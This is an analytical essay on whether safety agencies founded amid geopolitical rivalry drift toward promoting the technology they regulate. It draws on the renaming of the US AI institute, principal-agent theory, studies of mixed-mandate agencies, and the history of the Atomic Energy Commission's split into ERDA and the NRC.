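# Do safety institutions created under geopolitical threat stay focused on safety?

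## The question and how it can be measured

Governments often create protective bodies during a security crisis. Nuclear regulators, export control offices, biodefense programs and cyber agencies began at least partly this way, and since 2023 several governments have added institutes that test advanced AI models for dangers. Each body starts with a duty to prevent harm, but the foreign rivalry that helped create it also gives its government reasons to want technology that is stronger and more widely used than a rival's. It is an open question whether these bodies stay focused on preventing harm as the rivalry continues.

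The American AI institute is the most recent case to raise this question. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the US Commerce Department, and has had three names in three years. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. Neither later name includes the word "safety". The changes could mean that the institute has moved from guarding against a technology to promoting it, but the names may be a poor guide to its work. If its purpose has changed, that may be usual for bodies created in a security crisis, or for public agencies of any origin.

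### Safety, security and promotion

"Safety" and "security" are near-synonyms in ordinary speech, and some languages use one word for both. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *Anquan* Is the Same"), complains that Chinese engineers write *anquan* for both, so a review meeting can discuss a "safety risk" without settling whether the concern is a fault or an attacker.

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish safety from security by whether the harm is intended. They call an AI system safe if it avoids causing unintended harm to people, environments or institutions, even when its inputs, goals or training data are uncertain, and secure if it withstands deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. They illustrate this with a message sent down a noisy line. The sender attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text, and the receiver computes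 it again and compares the two to catch accidental garbling. An intruder could rewrite the message and compute a new checksum to match, so guarding against tampering requires a code that depends on a secret key. Accidents and attacks therefore call for different tools, and often for different experts. In another of their examples, a medical AI system may protect its data from theft and still be unsafe because of biases built into it.

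Zhao borrows a shorthand from Bloomfield and Rushby, two specialists in critical systems, in which safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings and security concerns the harm its surroundings may do to the system. This mostly agrees with a distinction based on intent, but the two differ over misuse. If someone uses an AI model to help design a pathogen, the shorthand makes it a safety matter because the harm comes from the system, while the intent makes it a security matter. Zhao does not offer the shorthand as a full definition, and counts misusers among the sources of security risk. Lin and colleagues note that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* also put malicious use under "safety". The phrase "AI safety" often covers both accidents and hostile acts.

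Intent is the more useful test for government bodies, since police, armed forces and intelligence services deal with people who mean harm, whatever their target. It also makes it easier to see what may change when a body moves from "safety" to "security". If "safety" in the broad sense includes both accidents and attacks, the body keeps its work on attacks and may drop its work on accidents.

Buildings can illustrate each term. Safety includes a frame that stands up in a storm, while security includes a lock that keeps out burglars. A city inspector who can refuse to let tenants move in has a protective mission, which is a duty to prevent harm from a technology or hazard, whatever the office is called. A city office that offers developers tax breaks for more and taller towers does capability promotion, which is work meant to make a technology more powerful, more widely used or more competitive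 against a rival's.

If the inspectors stop checking beams and check only locks, the loss to tenants may be grave, but the office still exists to protect them and can still refuse a permit. If the inspectors instead start recruiting developers, they are judged by the number of towers built, and every refusal counts against them. A change from safety to security therefore differs from a change to promotion, even though both may remove "safety" from an institution's name. A security body will also prevent some accidents, because attackers exploit ordinary flaws, but it has little reason to look for flaws that no attacker could use.

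### Five indicators

An institution's name, legal duties, inflation-adjusted budget, published output, and supervising officials all help to establish what it is doing, but each can mislead.

A name is the easiest of these to observe and to change. President Trump signed an order on September 29, 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and the institute's third name matches the new vocabulary. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the order kept the existing legal definition of AI and attached the words "super intelligence" to it. The institute's work also appears unchanged, at least on paper. Its own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, has the same six duties as the list of June 2025, nearly word for word, with "SI"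 in place of "AI".

The 2025 renaming is harder to interpret, and observers immediately disagreed about it. The president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit advocacy group, saw the new center's focus on vulnerabilities and model evaluation as showing an understanding that innovation and security belong together. Carvao (2025), writing the day after the announcement, described a change of emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". A month later Carvao (2025) went further, calling the new name "a mark of a deeper change in national priorities". These interpretations were all based on the same few words, and more words of that kind would not have settled the disagreement.

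Legal duties are better evidence, because they commit a body to something. Their source matters as well as their content, since only the legislature can rewrite a statute, but the next minister can quickly replace an order or statement. One list can also mix purposes. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists duties that include testing AI models for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks and guarding American technologies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Testing for weapons risks is protective security work, while lobbying against foreign rules is promotion. A count of duties does not show how many people work on each, and a law may stay unchanged while the office responsible for carrying it out has no staff.

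In the United States, an empty office of this kind is quite possible because Congress normally creates and funds agencies through separate laws. An authorization creates or continues an agency or program and defines what it may do. An appropriation lets the agency commit and spend money, usually for one year. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno 2023), a Congressional Research Service guide, explains that an authorization provides no funding by itself. An authorization may name a sum, which congressional rules treat as a ceiling on what later bills may provide. Congress can provide less, so the sum is not the agency's budget, though it is easy to mistake for one.

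A program can also continue after its authorization expires. House rules since 1837 and Senate rules since 1850 have generally limited appropriations to purposes that an earlier law authorized, but these are rules of procedure, which each chamber can waive. Congress can therefore keep funding a program whose authorization has run out. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Budget Process* calls such funding "unauthorized appropriations". An expired authorization is thus weak evidence that a program has ended. Authorizations had more chances to lapse after 1945. Saturno cites testimony from 1965 that about 95 percent of programs had long-term or indefinite authorizations at the end of the Second World War, while twenty years later nearly a third of the budget depended on yearly renewal.

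Budgets need two corrections before they can be used as evidence. The simpler one adjusts for inflation by dividing the later budget by the ratio of later prices to earlier prices. If an agency receives $10 million every year while prices rise by 3 percent a year, after five years its budget buys what about $8.6 million bought at the start, a fall of about 14 percent.

Correcting for purpose takes more work. Suppose an agency's budget doubles in real terms, from $10 million to $20 million, while its spending on accident prevention falls from $8 million to $4 million. The share spent on protection has dropped from 80 percent to 20 percent, but the total alone would suggest that the agency's protective work is thriving. An outsider may have trouble finding this split because appropriations often come as lump sums and, as Saturno observes, their accounts need not match the structure of the authorizing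 laws. Staff numbers by task, where an agency publishes them, are a useful check.

An institute's published test results, warnings, standards and refusals are the most direct measure of its work. Counting them is a poor measure, because what matters is whom the findings inconvenience. NIST's page lists a recent assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The institute can use such an assessment to warn users about flaws and to inform officials of a competitor's progress, and its duties cover both. A lack of publications is also hard to interpret. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the institute had stopped publishing its research, and that in August Congress had begun asking why. An institute may stop publishing because its work has become secret, its experts have left, or a superior dislikes the results, and a staff list would show only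 the loss of experts.

The last indicator is the reporting line, meaning the officials who can appoint a body's head, set its priorities and hold back its findings. The Trump administration planned in October 2026 to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. ABC News reported that critics of the closer relationship feared officials might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others expected it to bring prominence and perhaps more money. Both predictions are reasonable, but establishing how a new superior affected a body's findings requires examining its later output.

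When the indicators conflict, an institution's duties and spending deserve more weight than its name. Published findings that embarrass a powerful domestic industry also deserve a good deal of weight, because an institution that had turned to promoting that industry would have little reason to publish them.

### Four outcomes

Together, the indicators can distinguish four outcomes. A body may keep its mission, or it may drift toward promotion. It may undergo security narrowing, in which it still protects against hostile actors and threats to national security but no longer covers accidents or wider social harm. Or it may suffer starvation, in which the protective mission stays in law but the government withdraws the money, staff or leadership needed to carry it out.

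| Outcome | Duties | Money and staff | Published output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission kept | Cover the same harms as at the founding | Protective work holds its value after inflation | Includes findings unwelcome to domestic industry |
| Drift to promotion | Gain tasks that speed or spread the technology | Growth goes to those tasks | Favors advantages, markets and rivals' progress |
| Security narrowing | Concentrate on attackers, weapons and foreign products | May rise | Continues on hostile threats, thins out on accidents |
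| Starvation | Unchanged | Fall, or posts stay vacant | Shrinks or stops |

An agency may not fit just one row. It can narrow its work to security while losing resources, or stop working on accidents in one decade and start promoting the industry in the next. Some agencies never had a purely protective mission. A legislature may give an agency a dual mandate, a legal duty both to promote an activity and to restrain it. When that agency promotes the activity, it is doing what its founding law required. Mission drift is a lasting change in what an agency does, away from its founding purpose, so the founding documents matter as much as the recent ones. The AI institutes have existed for only about three years, which makes it hard to tell a lasting change from one minister's preference.

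### Few cases, and famous ones

Even if every agency were classified correctly, we would still have to show that rivalry caused the outcome, and there are few cases to study. Suppose that six agencies had a founding threat, meaning a foreign danger or rivalry that governments cited when they created them, and that three of the six later drifted to promotion. If the six were a random sample from a large population of such agencies, the standard 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate of drift would run from about 12 percent to 88 percent. But they are not a random sample. Several answer to the same Congress and operated during the same wars and presidencies, so they provide less information than six independent cases would.

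The best-known cases are also a biased sample, because historians and journalists write more about agencies that failed than about those that did their job for decades. Suppose that five of twenty agencies drift from their mission and fifteen keep to it. If writers cover four of the five that drifted but only three of the other fifteen, someone who reads about all seven will find that 57 percent drifted, when the true figure is 25 percent. Agencies that governments abolished early also distort the sample, since they leave thin records and may be missing from it altogether. The remedy is to choose cases by how the agencies began, before looking at how they turned out, and to include the uneventful ones.

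A high rate of drift would prove little without a comparison group. If four in ten agencies founded under threat turn to promoting the technology they oversee, and four in ten other agencies do the same, then rivalry doesn't explain the drift, and the cause lies in something both kinds of agency share. If only one in ten of the other agencies do so, rivalry becomes a serious candidate but not a proven cause, because agencies founded in a security crisis more often oversee technologies that the state itself builds or buys, and that alone might push them toward promotion. Changes within a single agency can also help identify the cause. If rivalry drives the drift, the turn toward promotion should tend to come after the rivalry intensifies and to slow when it eases. A turn that came first, or that continued after the rivalry eased, would point to domestic causes that also affect agencies founded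 without a foreign threat.

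## Why agencies move away from a protective mission

The most common of these domestic causes is that some work is easier to measure than other work. A licensing office can count the licenses it issues but not the accidents it prevents, so overseers who want to reward good performance tend to reward issuing licenses. Staff respond by putting more effort into licensing, even if everyone involved cares about safety.

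### Two tasks and one reward

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modeled this problem with a principal, who wants work done, and an agent, who does it. In one of their examples, tying teachers' pay to test scores encourages them to drill basic skills at the expense of curiosity and creative thinking, which tests measure badly. Critics of the scheme preferred a fixed salary, and the model gives conditions under which they are right.

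The agent in the model divides effort between two tasks. The principal has an imperfect measure of effort on one task and no measure at all of the other, and pays a fixed wage plus a reward, α, for each unit of measured work. The best reward is:

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r × σ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ is the value to the principal of one more unit of effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the agent does more of it, and C₁₂ is the extra burden that work on one task adds to the other. In the denominator, r is the agent's dislike of risk and σ² is the amount of luck in the measure. A higher value of either lowers the best reward, because an agent whose pay depends on luck wants compensation for the risk.

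The numerator matters most for safety agencies. It is the value of the measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work that the measured work displaces. If the two tasks help each other, C₁₂ is negative, so the second term is added instead of subtracted, and a stronger reward makes sense.

Suppose an agency has 100 units of staff effort. With ten units, the staff can either issue 20 licenses, worth 20 points to the public, or avert one accident, worth 30 points. With no reward for either task, they split their effort evenly, issuing 100 licenses and averting five accidents, for a total of 250 points. Each point of reward per unit of licensing work moves ten units of effort from averting accidents to licensing. An overseer who considers licensing alone would set the reward at 2 points, the full value of a unit of licensing work. The staff would then spend 70 units on licensing and 30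 on averting accidents, so they would issue 140 licenses and avert three accidents, and the total would fall to 230 points. The overseer would see 40 percent more licenses and could easily attribute the two additional accidents to bad luck.

The formula gives the reward the overseer should have set for licensing. Every unit of effort spent on licensing is taken from accident prevention, so C₁₂/C₂₂ equals 1. If luck doesn't affect the license count, the denominator is also 1, and the best reward is 2 − 3 = −1. A negative reward would penalize licensing, but staff could avoid the penalty by withholding finished licenses, so the best workable reward is zero. If licensing displaced only a third as much accident work, the best reward would be 2 − 1 = 1, and a modest reward would make sense.

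The shift can also be total. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a building contractor who has no preference between finishing on time, which the customer can measure, and taking care, which the customer cannot. Any bonus for speed, however small, draws all the contractor's effort away from care. If a job done without care is worthless, the customer does best to pay a flat fee. This result assumes that people do some work willingly without a bonus, which seems reasonable for safety inspectors.

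Holmstrom and Milgrom also concluded that an employer should put the easily measured tasks in one job, with strong rewards, and the poorly measured ones in another. This is an early version of the case for separating safety from promotion.

### From employees to agencies

*Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009) applies the multitask model to US agencies, with Congress as the main principal. Congress can reward or punish an agency by changing its budget or jurisdiction, and can call its head to an unpleasant hearing. The president can dismiss appointees or block an agency's plans. These tools are less precise than wages and take up more of the overseers' time. Even so, Biber expects agencies to do too much toward goals that are easy to measure, and too little toward goals that are hard to measure and conflict with them. This happens when overseers are unsure of an agency's commitment and judge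 it by results they can count, even if the agency is neither lazy nor under the influence of industry.

Biber's main example is the US Forest Service. A 1960 law told the service to manage national forests for recreation, grazing, timber, water, wildlife, and fish. For many years its planning rules set numerical targets for timber but only general standards for most other uses, and managers judged field staff partly by whether they met timber quotas. Most of its recruits were foresters, whose profession also valued timber production. The service gave other uses more weight in the late 1980s and 1990s, partly because it had begun to hire people from other professions.

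The Forest Service may also have been doing what Congress wanted. Many members of the subcommittees that controlled its budget came from timber districts and pressed for more logging. Biber acknowledges this, but argues that the agency's own culture also kept it from gathering information about wildlife and other uses. An agency that neglects a legal duty may be obeying the people who fund it, which a study of its statute alone would miss.

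Biber weighs several remedies. Congress can take a decision back from an agency, as it did in 1964, when it reserved for itself the power to create or abolish wilderness areas. Each change now requires a statute, and dozens have followed, so this remedy suits only a few large decisions. Congress can also split an agency, as it did with the Atomic Energy Commission. Economists and political scientists propose this solution most often, but it works badly when the goals are closely connected. Separate agencies for logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same land would need a coordinator, who would face the original conflict.

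Another remedy is to make an agency collect information about the goal it neglects. Since 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major projects. By 2002 they were producing about 500 full statements and 50,000 shorter assessments a year. Biber suggests that the most important effect may have come from the biologists and other specialists whom agencies hired to write these studies, because they brought different values. But an agency can keep such staff away from important decisions, or pay contractors to write the studies.

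Congress can also give another agency a role in decisions. Allowing that agency only to comment adds little burden, but its comments are easy to ignore. It has much more influence if it can block decisions, as the Fish and Wildlife Service can when a federal project threatens an endangered species, but this power leads to lawsuits and delay.

### What a mixed mandate costs

The Forest Service is a single, well-known case, but Carrigan (2012), in *Structured to Fail*, compared 144 agencies. From 2002 to 2008, the White House budget office rated almost every federal program, partly on whether it achieved its goals. Carrigan averaged the results scores of 1,062 programs for each agency, on a scale from 0 to 100, giving larger programs more weight.

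| Type of agency | Number | Average results score |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation only | 11 | 63.3 |
| No regulation | 95 | 56.2 |
| Regulation and other programs | 38 | 47.9 |

The mixed agencies scored about 9 points lower than all the others taken together. If there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap this large less than 2 percent of the time. After Carrigan allowed for agencies' funding and political leanings, the gap was about 9.5 points, or about 20 percent of the average mixed agency's score. It was almost the same in a comparison of agencies within the same department. Most other combinations, such as research alongside other programs, had no clear effect, although agencies that combined direct federal services with other work also did worse.

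A mixed mandate is only one of many influences on an agency's score. Together with funding and political leaning, it accounted for about 11 percent of the variation. The scores were also partly political, since they came from George W. Bush's administration and were higher for agencies with more conservative reputations.

*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (Carrigan, 2018) found that agencies with more programs performed worse largely because they more often had to support and restrain the same target, such as a company they both assist and inspect. Staff in that position were less certain of their agency's priorities, which helped to explain the poorer results. The earlier study had found a similar but small difference. About 29 percent of staff in mixed regulators strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with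 32 percent elsewhere.

In the 2012 results, mixed agencies' regulatory programs and their other programs scored almost the same, at 49.0 and 48.2. This does not fit the multitask model well, because the regulatory programs should have scored lower if staff were moving their effort from regulation to other work. The result looks more like general confusion than a shift toward promotion. However, the scores could have missed such a shift because they measured progress toward agencies' written goals. A regulator that met its inspection target but inspected less carefully might have scored well. Carrigan's work is therefore good evidence that conflicting duties make agencies less effective, but weak evidence that they turn regulators into promoters.

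### When a split makes things worse

Governments may still sometimes do better to keep conflicting duties in one agency. Carrigan made this case in *Clarity or collaboration* (2017), using a formal model in which a politician assigns two goals either to one agency or to two. A single agency suffers from unclear priorities, while two agencies find it harder to coordinate. The choice matters even if politicians and agencies agree about the goals.

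A simplified example shows the trade-off. Suppose an inspector can prevent an accident only with full attention and up-to-date information from the licensing staff, and that the two are independent. In a separate safety agency, the inspector gives full attention 90 percent of the time but has the information only 60 percent of the time, and so succeeds 54 percent of the time. In a combined agency, competing duties mean the inspector gives full attention only 70 percent of the time, but has the information 95 percent of the time, and so succeeds about 67 percent of the time. If the inspector did not need the information, the success rate would be 90 percent in the separate agency and 70 percent in the combined one.

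In Carrigan's model, coordination matters more when unclear priorities do more damage, so the agency with the least clear priorities is not necessarily the best one to split. Uncertainty can even help an agency that is wrong about which goals politicians value most, presumably because it is less likely to put all its effort into the wrong goal.

After the financial crisis, Congress had to decide whether the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, should keep supervising banks. Critics argued that it should not, because its focus on monetary policy had made it a poor supervisor. Its chairman, Ben Bernanke, and a former chairman, Paul Volcker, replied that its expertise made it uniquely qualified to oversee large banks, and defenders added that contact with banks supplied data for monetary policy. In 2010 Congress left supervision with the Federal Reserve but created a new position, a vice chairman,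 to oversee that work. Congress also moved consumer protection to a new bureau that was formally part of the Federal Reserve but had its own head.

An agency can also try to manage the conflict internally. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015) describes agencies that put competing groups in separate offices or hire them from different professions. Separating them reduces confusion but loses some of the coordination that justified a combined agency. Ranking the goals gives staff a clearer direction, but a low-ranked goal may still concern a serious public danger. The case for combining tasks may be especially strong for a new technology, because the people who understand its hazards are often the people developing it.

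### Three agencies without a foreign threat

Conflicts of this kind also arise in agencies that were not founded to meet a foreign threat. The US Minerals Management Service began in 1982, after the Geological Survey had struggled to combine collecting royalties with its scientific work. The new agency regulated offshore drilling, leased areas of seabed to oil companies and collected the revenue. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig led to a spill of several million barrels of oil in the Gulf of Mexico. About a month later Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced a plan to divide the agency, saying it had "three distinct and conflicting missions". By October 2011 three separate bodies had taken over its work.

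These conflicting duties dated from 1982, but the pressure to promote drilling grew later. A Cato Institute review of Carrigan's later book recounts that Congress almost abolished MMS a little over a decade after its creation. The agency's leaders wanted a larger role in raising revenue, and a 1995 law on deepwater royalties gave it a mission to increase leasing. Revenue then helped secure the agency's future. The original mandate made this shift possible, but the new demand for oil and money better explains its timing.

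Some critics also blamed the industry fees that partly funded MMS. Carrigan and Poole reply that the fees came from leases not yet producing oil or gas, so the agency had a financial reason to refuse permission to produce.

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which was responsible for promoting nuclear power. After the meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, critics argued that this conflict of interest had weakened the regulator. If they were right, a purely protective mandate would not have been enough, because the agency would still have answered to a ministry that promoted the industry it regulated.

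The US Federal Aviation Administration had a duty to promote aviation as well as to keep it safe. In 1996 Congress cut back the promotional duty, a milder remedy than splitting the agency. Some of that duty remained, and under the US Code of 2000, which Biber quotes, the agency's head had to encourage "the development of civil aeronautics and safety of air commerce". In 2009 Biber still counted the agency among those with conflicting goals.

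These agencies show that protection and promotion can conflict without a foreign rival. They cannot show how common the problem is, because MMS and the Japanese regulator became famous through disasters. Before the 2010 spill, President Obama and members of Congress had generally praised MMS. MMS is also an imperfect comparison, because domestic oil has strategic value even if no foreign threat prompted the agency's creation.

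### What each explanation predicts

Rivalry, a dual mandate and a change of government could each move an agency toward promotion, but each should produce a different pattern. In the multitask model, rivalry raises the reward for work that shows who is ahead, such as building weapons or exporting products, without making accident prevention any easier to measure. If rivalry is the main cause, even agencies with purely protective duties should turn toward promotion as it intensifies. Agencies whose technology gives no advantage over the rival should change much less, even under the same president. But a foreign enemy also makes governments value work against spies and saboteurs, so rivalry may lead to security narrowing instead.

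If a dual mandate is the main cause, the protective work should be weak from early in the agency's life, with or without a rival. Regulators with dual mandates should favor promotion about as much in oil or aviation as in nuclear power or weapons exports. Agencies with only a protective duty should keep to it during the same rivalry. Removing the promotional duty should strengthen the protective work even while the rivalry continues, unless the two tasks depended on close coordination. A mandate that stays the same for decades cannot by itself explain why an agency changed in a particular year.

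A change of government should have a faster effect, starting soon after new officials take office. Carrigan and Poole give the example of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US laws against job discrimination. In 1981 President Reagan appointed Michael Connolly, who favored business, as its general counsel. The commission's lawsuits fell almost immediately and rose just as abruptly when Connolly left. If changes of government are the main cause, agencies with very different duties should change at about the same time, including some that have nothing to do with the foreign rival.

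How an agency changes should depend on whether it is useful to the new president. *Reconsidering the Politics-Administration Divide* (2024) describes how presidents build up agencies whose goals match their own. Agencies whose goals conflict with the president's can perform worse, because they cannot adapt or because their new leaders choose damaging strategies. A protective agency out of favor may therefore be more likely to lose staff and money than to become a promoter.

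The causes often overlap. A new government may take office as a rivalry intensifies and then give an agency a dual mandate. It may also cite a foreign threat to justify changes it wanted for domestic reasons, a possibility central to Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast's theory of crisis-born departments. Officials' references to a rival are therefore weak evidence that rivalry caused a change. The most useful cases are those where one cause changes while the others stay roughly the same, such as a new president during a steady rivalry, or a sudden foreign challenge in the middle of a president's term.

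## Nuclear agencies since 1946

Over eighty years, American nuclear regulators have worked with and without a dual mandate, during rivalries with the Soviet Union and then China, and under presidents who wanted very different things from them.

### A weapons agency gains two more duties

President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946, and the five-member Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the wartime bomb laboratories and factories in January 1947. The government owned every reactor, and the commission controlled the technical information. The United States had also proposed that an international body take over all dangerous nuclear work, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports one explanation, that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance.

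Congress wanted the AEC to develop peaceful uses of the atom as well as weapons, but rivalry with the Soviet Union soon gave weapons priority. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb five months later, and the Korean War led to a three-year expansion that cost about $3 billion. According to *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission* (Buck, 1983), an Energy Department history, military programs took most of the commission's time and money for two decades. Building weapons was part of the commission's founding purpose and preventing reactor accidents hardly featured in it, so this focus on weapons was not mission drift.

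In 1954 the same rivalry led Congress to reverse its policy on civilian power. Forecasts of electricity demand showed no urgent need for reactors, but officials feared that Britain and especially the Soviet Union would build them first. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) quotes AEC commissioner Thomas Murray, who warned in 1953 of a "nuclear power race" that could draw countries in need of energy toward the Soviet Union. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the technology to private companies and directed the AEC both to encourage them and to protect the public from radiation. The commission, which already built weapons, now had to promote reactors and regulate them. Rivalry did much to create this dual mandate, so the two are not independent explanations of what followed.

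The new duties conflicted within two years. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it consumes, on Lake Erie within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, reported that it had too little information to be sure the reactor could run safely there. While the AEC was still reviewing the application, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House committee that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The AEC offered its congressional overseers the panel's report only if they kept it confidential, and refused to give it to Michigan's governor.

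On August 2 the commissioners approved construction by three votes to one, with Murray against. The company would have to settle the safety questions before it could operate the reactor. Commissioner Harold Vance conceded that the AEC would not ordinarily issue a permit at that stage, but said waiting might "delay a very important program".

Walker and Wellock's explanation resembles the multitask model. A reactor under construction was a tangible sign of progress, while safety was a matter of judgment, and officials found it easier to assume that someone would solve the safety problems than that someone would build the reactors. Congress had encouraged this attitude. A 1956 bill would have required the AEC to build six pilot plants, and its supporters argued that the country was falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union. The bill failed narrowly, but the threat of another like it remained.

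The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, asked its staff whether to create a separate regulator. The staff advised against it, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. Instead, a 1957 law gave the advisory committee a statutory basis, made its reports on license applications public and required a public hearing on each reactor. The AEC disliked these reforms but accepted them because it badly wanted another part of the law, which gave reactor owners $500 million of government insurance on top of the $60 million that private insurers offered.

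### Money, staff and the reactor boom

The AEC began to separate its regulators from its developers in the early 1960s. In 1961 it put the regulatory staff under a director who reported straight to the commissioners, and in 1963 it moved them to a different building. The same commissioners still made the final decisions on both regulation and development. The AEC's total budget is a poor guide to how it treated safety. By Buck's figures, it spent $2.40 billion in fiscal 1966 and $2.31 billion in fiscal 1974, a fall of about a third after inflation. Weapons and peaceful uses received roughly equal shares for the first time in 1966.

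The regulators became overstretched when utilities began buying reactors in large numbers. Orders rose from four in 1965 to 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Between 1965 and 1970 the regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent and its licensing and inspection caseload by about 600 percent, so each employee had nearly five times as much work. The work was also harder because manufacturers were designing reactors of up to 1,000 megawatts, while operating experience extended only to about 200. One utility executive compared the permit process to the Spanish Inquisition as the average wait for a construction permit grew from about a year to more than 18 months.

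This boom had mainly commercial causes and owed little to rivalry with the Soviet Union. General Electric and Westinghouse sold early plants at a loss to win customers, and utilities saw nuclear power as a way to avoid the cost of cleaning up coal smoke. Relations with the Soviet Union had also eased somewhat. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests, and President Johnson soon ordered a 25 percent cut in the production of enriched uranium. The heaviest pressure on the agency's safety staff came from commercial demand, which the law already required the agency to encourage.

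Development had far more money than regulation. According to the Senate Committee on Government Operations' June 1974 report, *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, the funding requested for the fast breeder alone was $473 million for fiscal 1975, nearly two-thirds of the civilian fission program. The entire successor regulator, the NRC, expected to commit about $480 million in fiscal 1984, according to one of its budget documents. In 1975 prices, that was roughly half the breeder request.

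### The emergency cooling dispute

The breeder also competed directly with safety research. Radioactive decay keeps heating nuclear fuel after a reactor shuts down. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system must flood the core before the fuel melts. In the small reactors of the 1950s, experts trusted the containment building, a massive shell around the reactor, to hold the radioactivity even if the core melted. The new reactors produced much more heat, and manufacturers had not enlarged the containment buildings in proportion.

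After a warning from the advisory committee, the AEC appointed a task force in 1966 under William Ergen, a former committee member. The task force reported in October 1967 that a meltdown was improbable but could breach the containment if emergency cooling failed. Public safety now depended heavily on cooling systems that engineers had barely tested.

The AEC had planned a test reactor in Idaho since the early 1960s to study this kind of accident. Weak management, a design change and reduced funding delayed it. The AEC also moved money to the fast breeder from this project and other research on the safety of existing reactor types, although the advisory committee and its own regulatory staff objected. The effect of the dual mandate is easy to trace here, because the same officials controlled both budgets and preferred the new reactor.

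In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran small preliminary tests. They heated a simulated core with electricity, let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency coolant. Steam pressure blocked the incoming water, and about 90 percent of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The model was a poor copy of a power reactor, with a core 9 inches long instead of 144, so the tests did not prove that real systems would fail. But the methods of analysis the AEC relied on to judge real reactors had not predicted the result.

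Harold Price, the director of regulation, gave a new task force a month to write a paper on the problem. The AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, called the White House budget office to plead for more money for safety research on existing reactor types, which he had never done before. The AEC also tried to keep the results from the public and withheld information from the Joint Committee. Utilities and the committee were demanding faster licensing, and Seaborg was seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder reactor. Nixon announced that support on June 4, 1971.

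On June 19, before the task force had finished, Price presented the AEC's interim standards, which limited how much heat a reactor could generate and would force some utilities to run their plants at lower power. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded in 1969 to protest the misuse of technology, called the standards vague, and scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared some of its doubts. Hearings began in early 1972 and took 135 days over a year and a half. The transcripts ran to more than 22,000 pages and exposed disagreements among the AEC's experts. The final rule made a few small but important changes to the interim standards.

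The AEC responded to the finding by imposing limits that reduced utilities' output. Its promotional mission did more harm before the tests, when it diverted money from the research, and just after them, when it encouraged secrecy and haste. Walker and Wellock also reach a mixed verdict. They worked for the successor regulator, which might incline them to criticize the AEC, but they credit the AEC's regulatory staff with high standards that the industry had opposed.

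The AEC's attitude changed before the law governing it did. In July 1971 a federal court ruled that the agency had interpreted its duty to review environmental effects far too narrowly. James Schlesinger became chairman the next month, and he and the other commissioners decided not to appeal. In October he told industry leaders that they should not expect the AEC to fight their political and commercial battles, and that it would act mainly as a referee. A new chairman could evidently take only months to change how the agency balanced its duties, though Schlesinger did not win back the trust the agency had lost.

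### The split of 1974

The AEC's critics wanted its regulators to be independent of its developers. After Arab states cut off oil exports to the United States in October 1973, Nixon also wanted a separate licensing agency, but he hoped it would approve reactors faster. The foreign threat was now dependence on imported oil, and the Soviet Union played little part in the debate. The Senate Committee on Government Operations wanted a new energy research agency to make the country capable of self-sufficiency as early as 1984. It described separating regulation from promotion as an additional purpose.

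President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974. The following January, the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) took over the AEC's laboratories and weapons work, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over its regulation. The Senate committee expected ERDA to receive 5,988 permanent AEC employees, about 85,000 contract workers and nearly $3.8 billion in AEC programs. It worried that nuclear specialists would dominate the new agency, and proposed minimum funding for other kinds of energy. In 1975 Congress authorized another $50.2 million for the NRC's first fiscal year, but more than half of this reflected a change in the treatment of revenue the AEC had been able to keep.

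Licensing still required a construction permit and then an operating license, but the NRC's commissioners had no reactor program to advance. The law also gave them authority over some of the government's demonstration reactors, whose developer would have to satisfy an outside regulator. Safety research changed more than licensing did. The NRC gained its own research office, and developers could no longer take its research money for the breeder reactor, although the NRC still needed ERDA's laboratories for many experiments.

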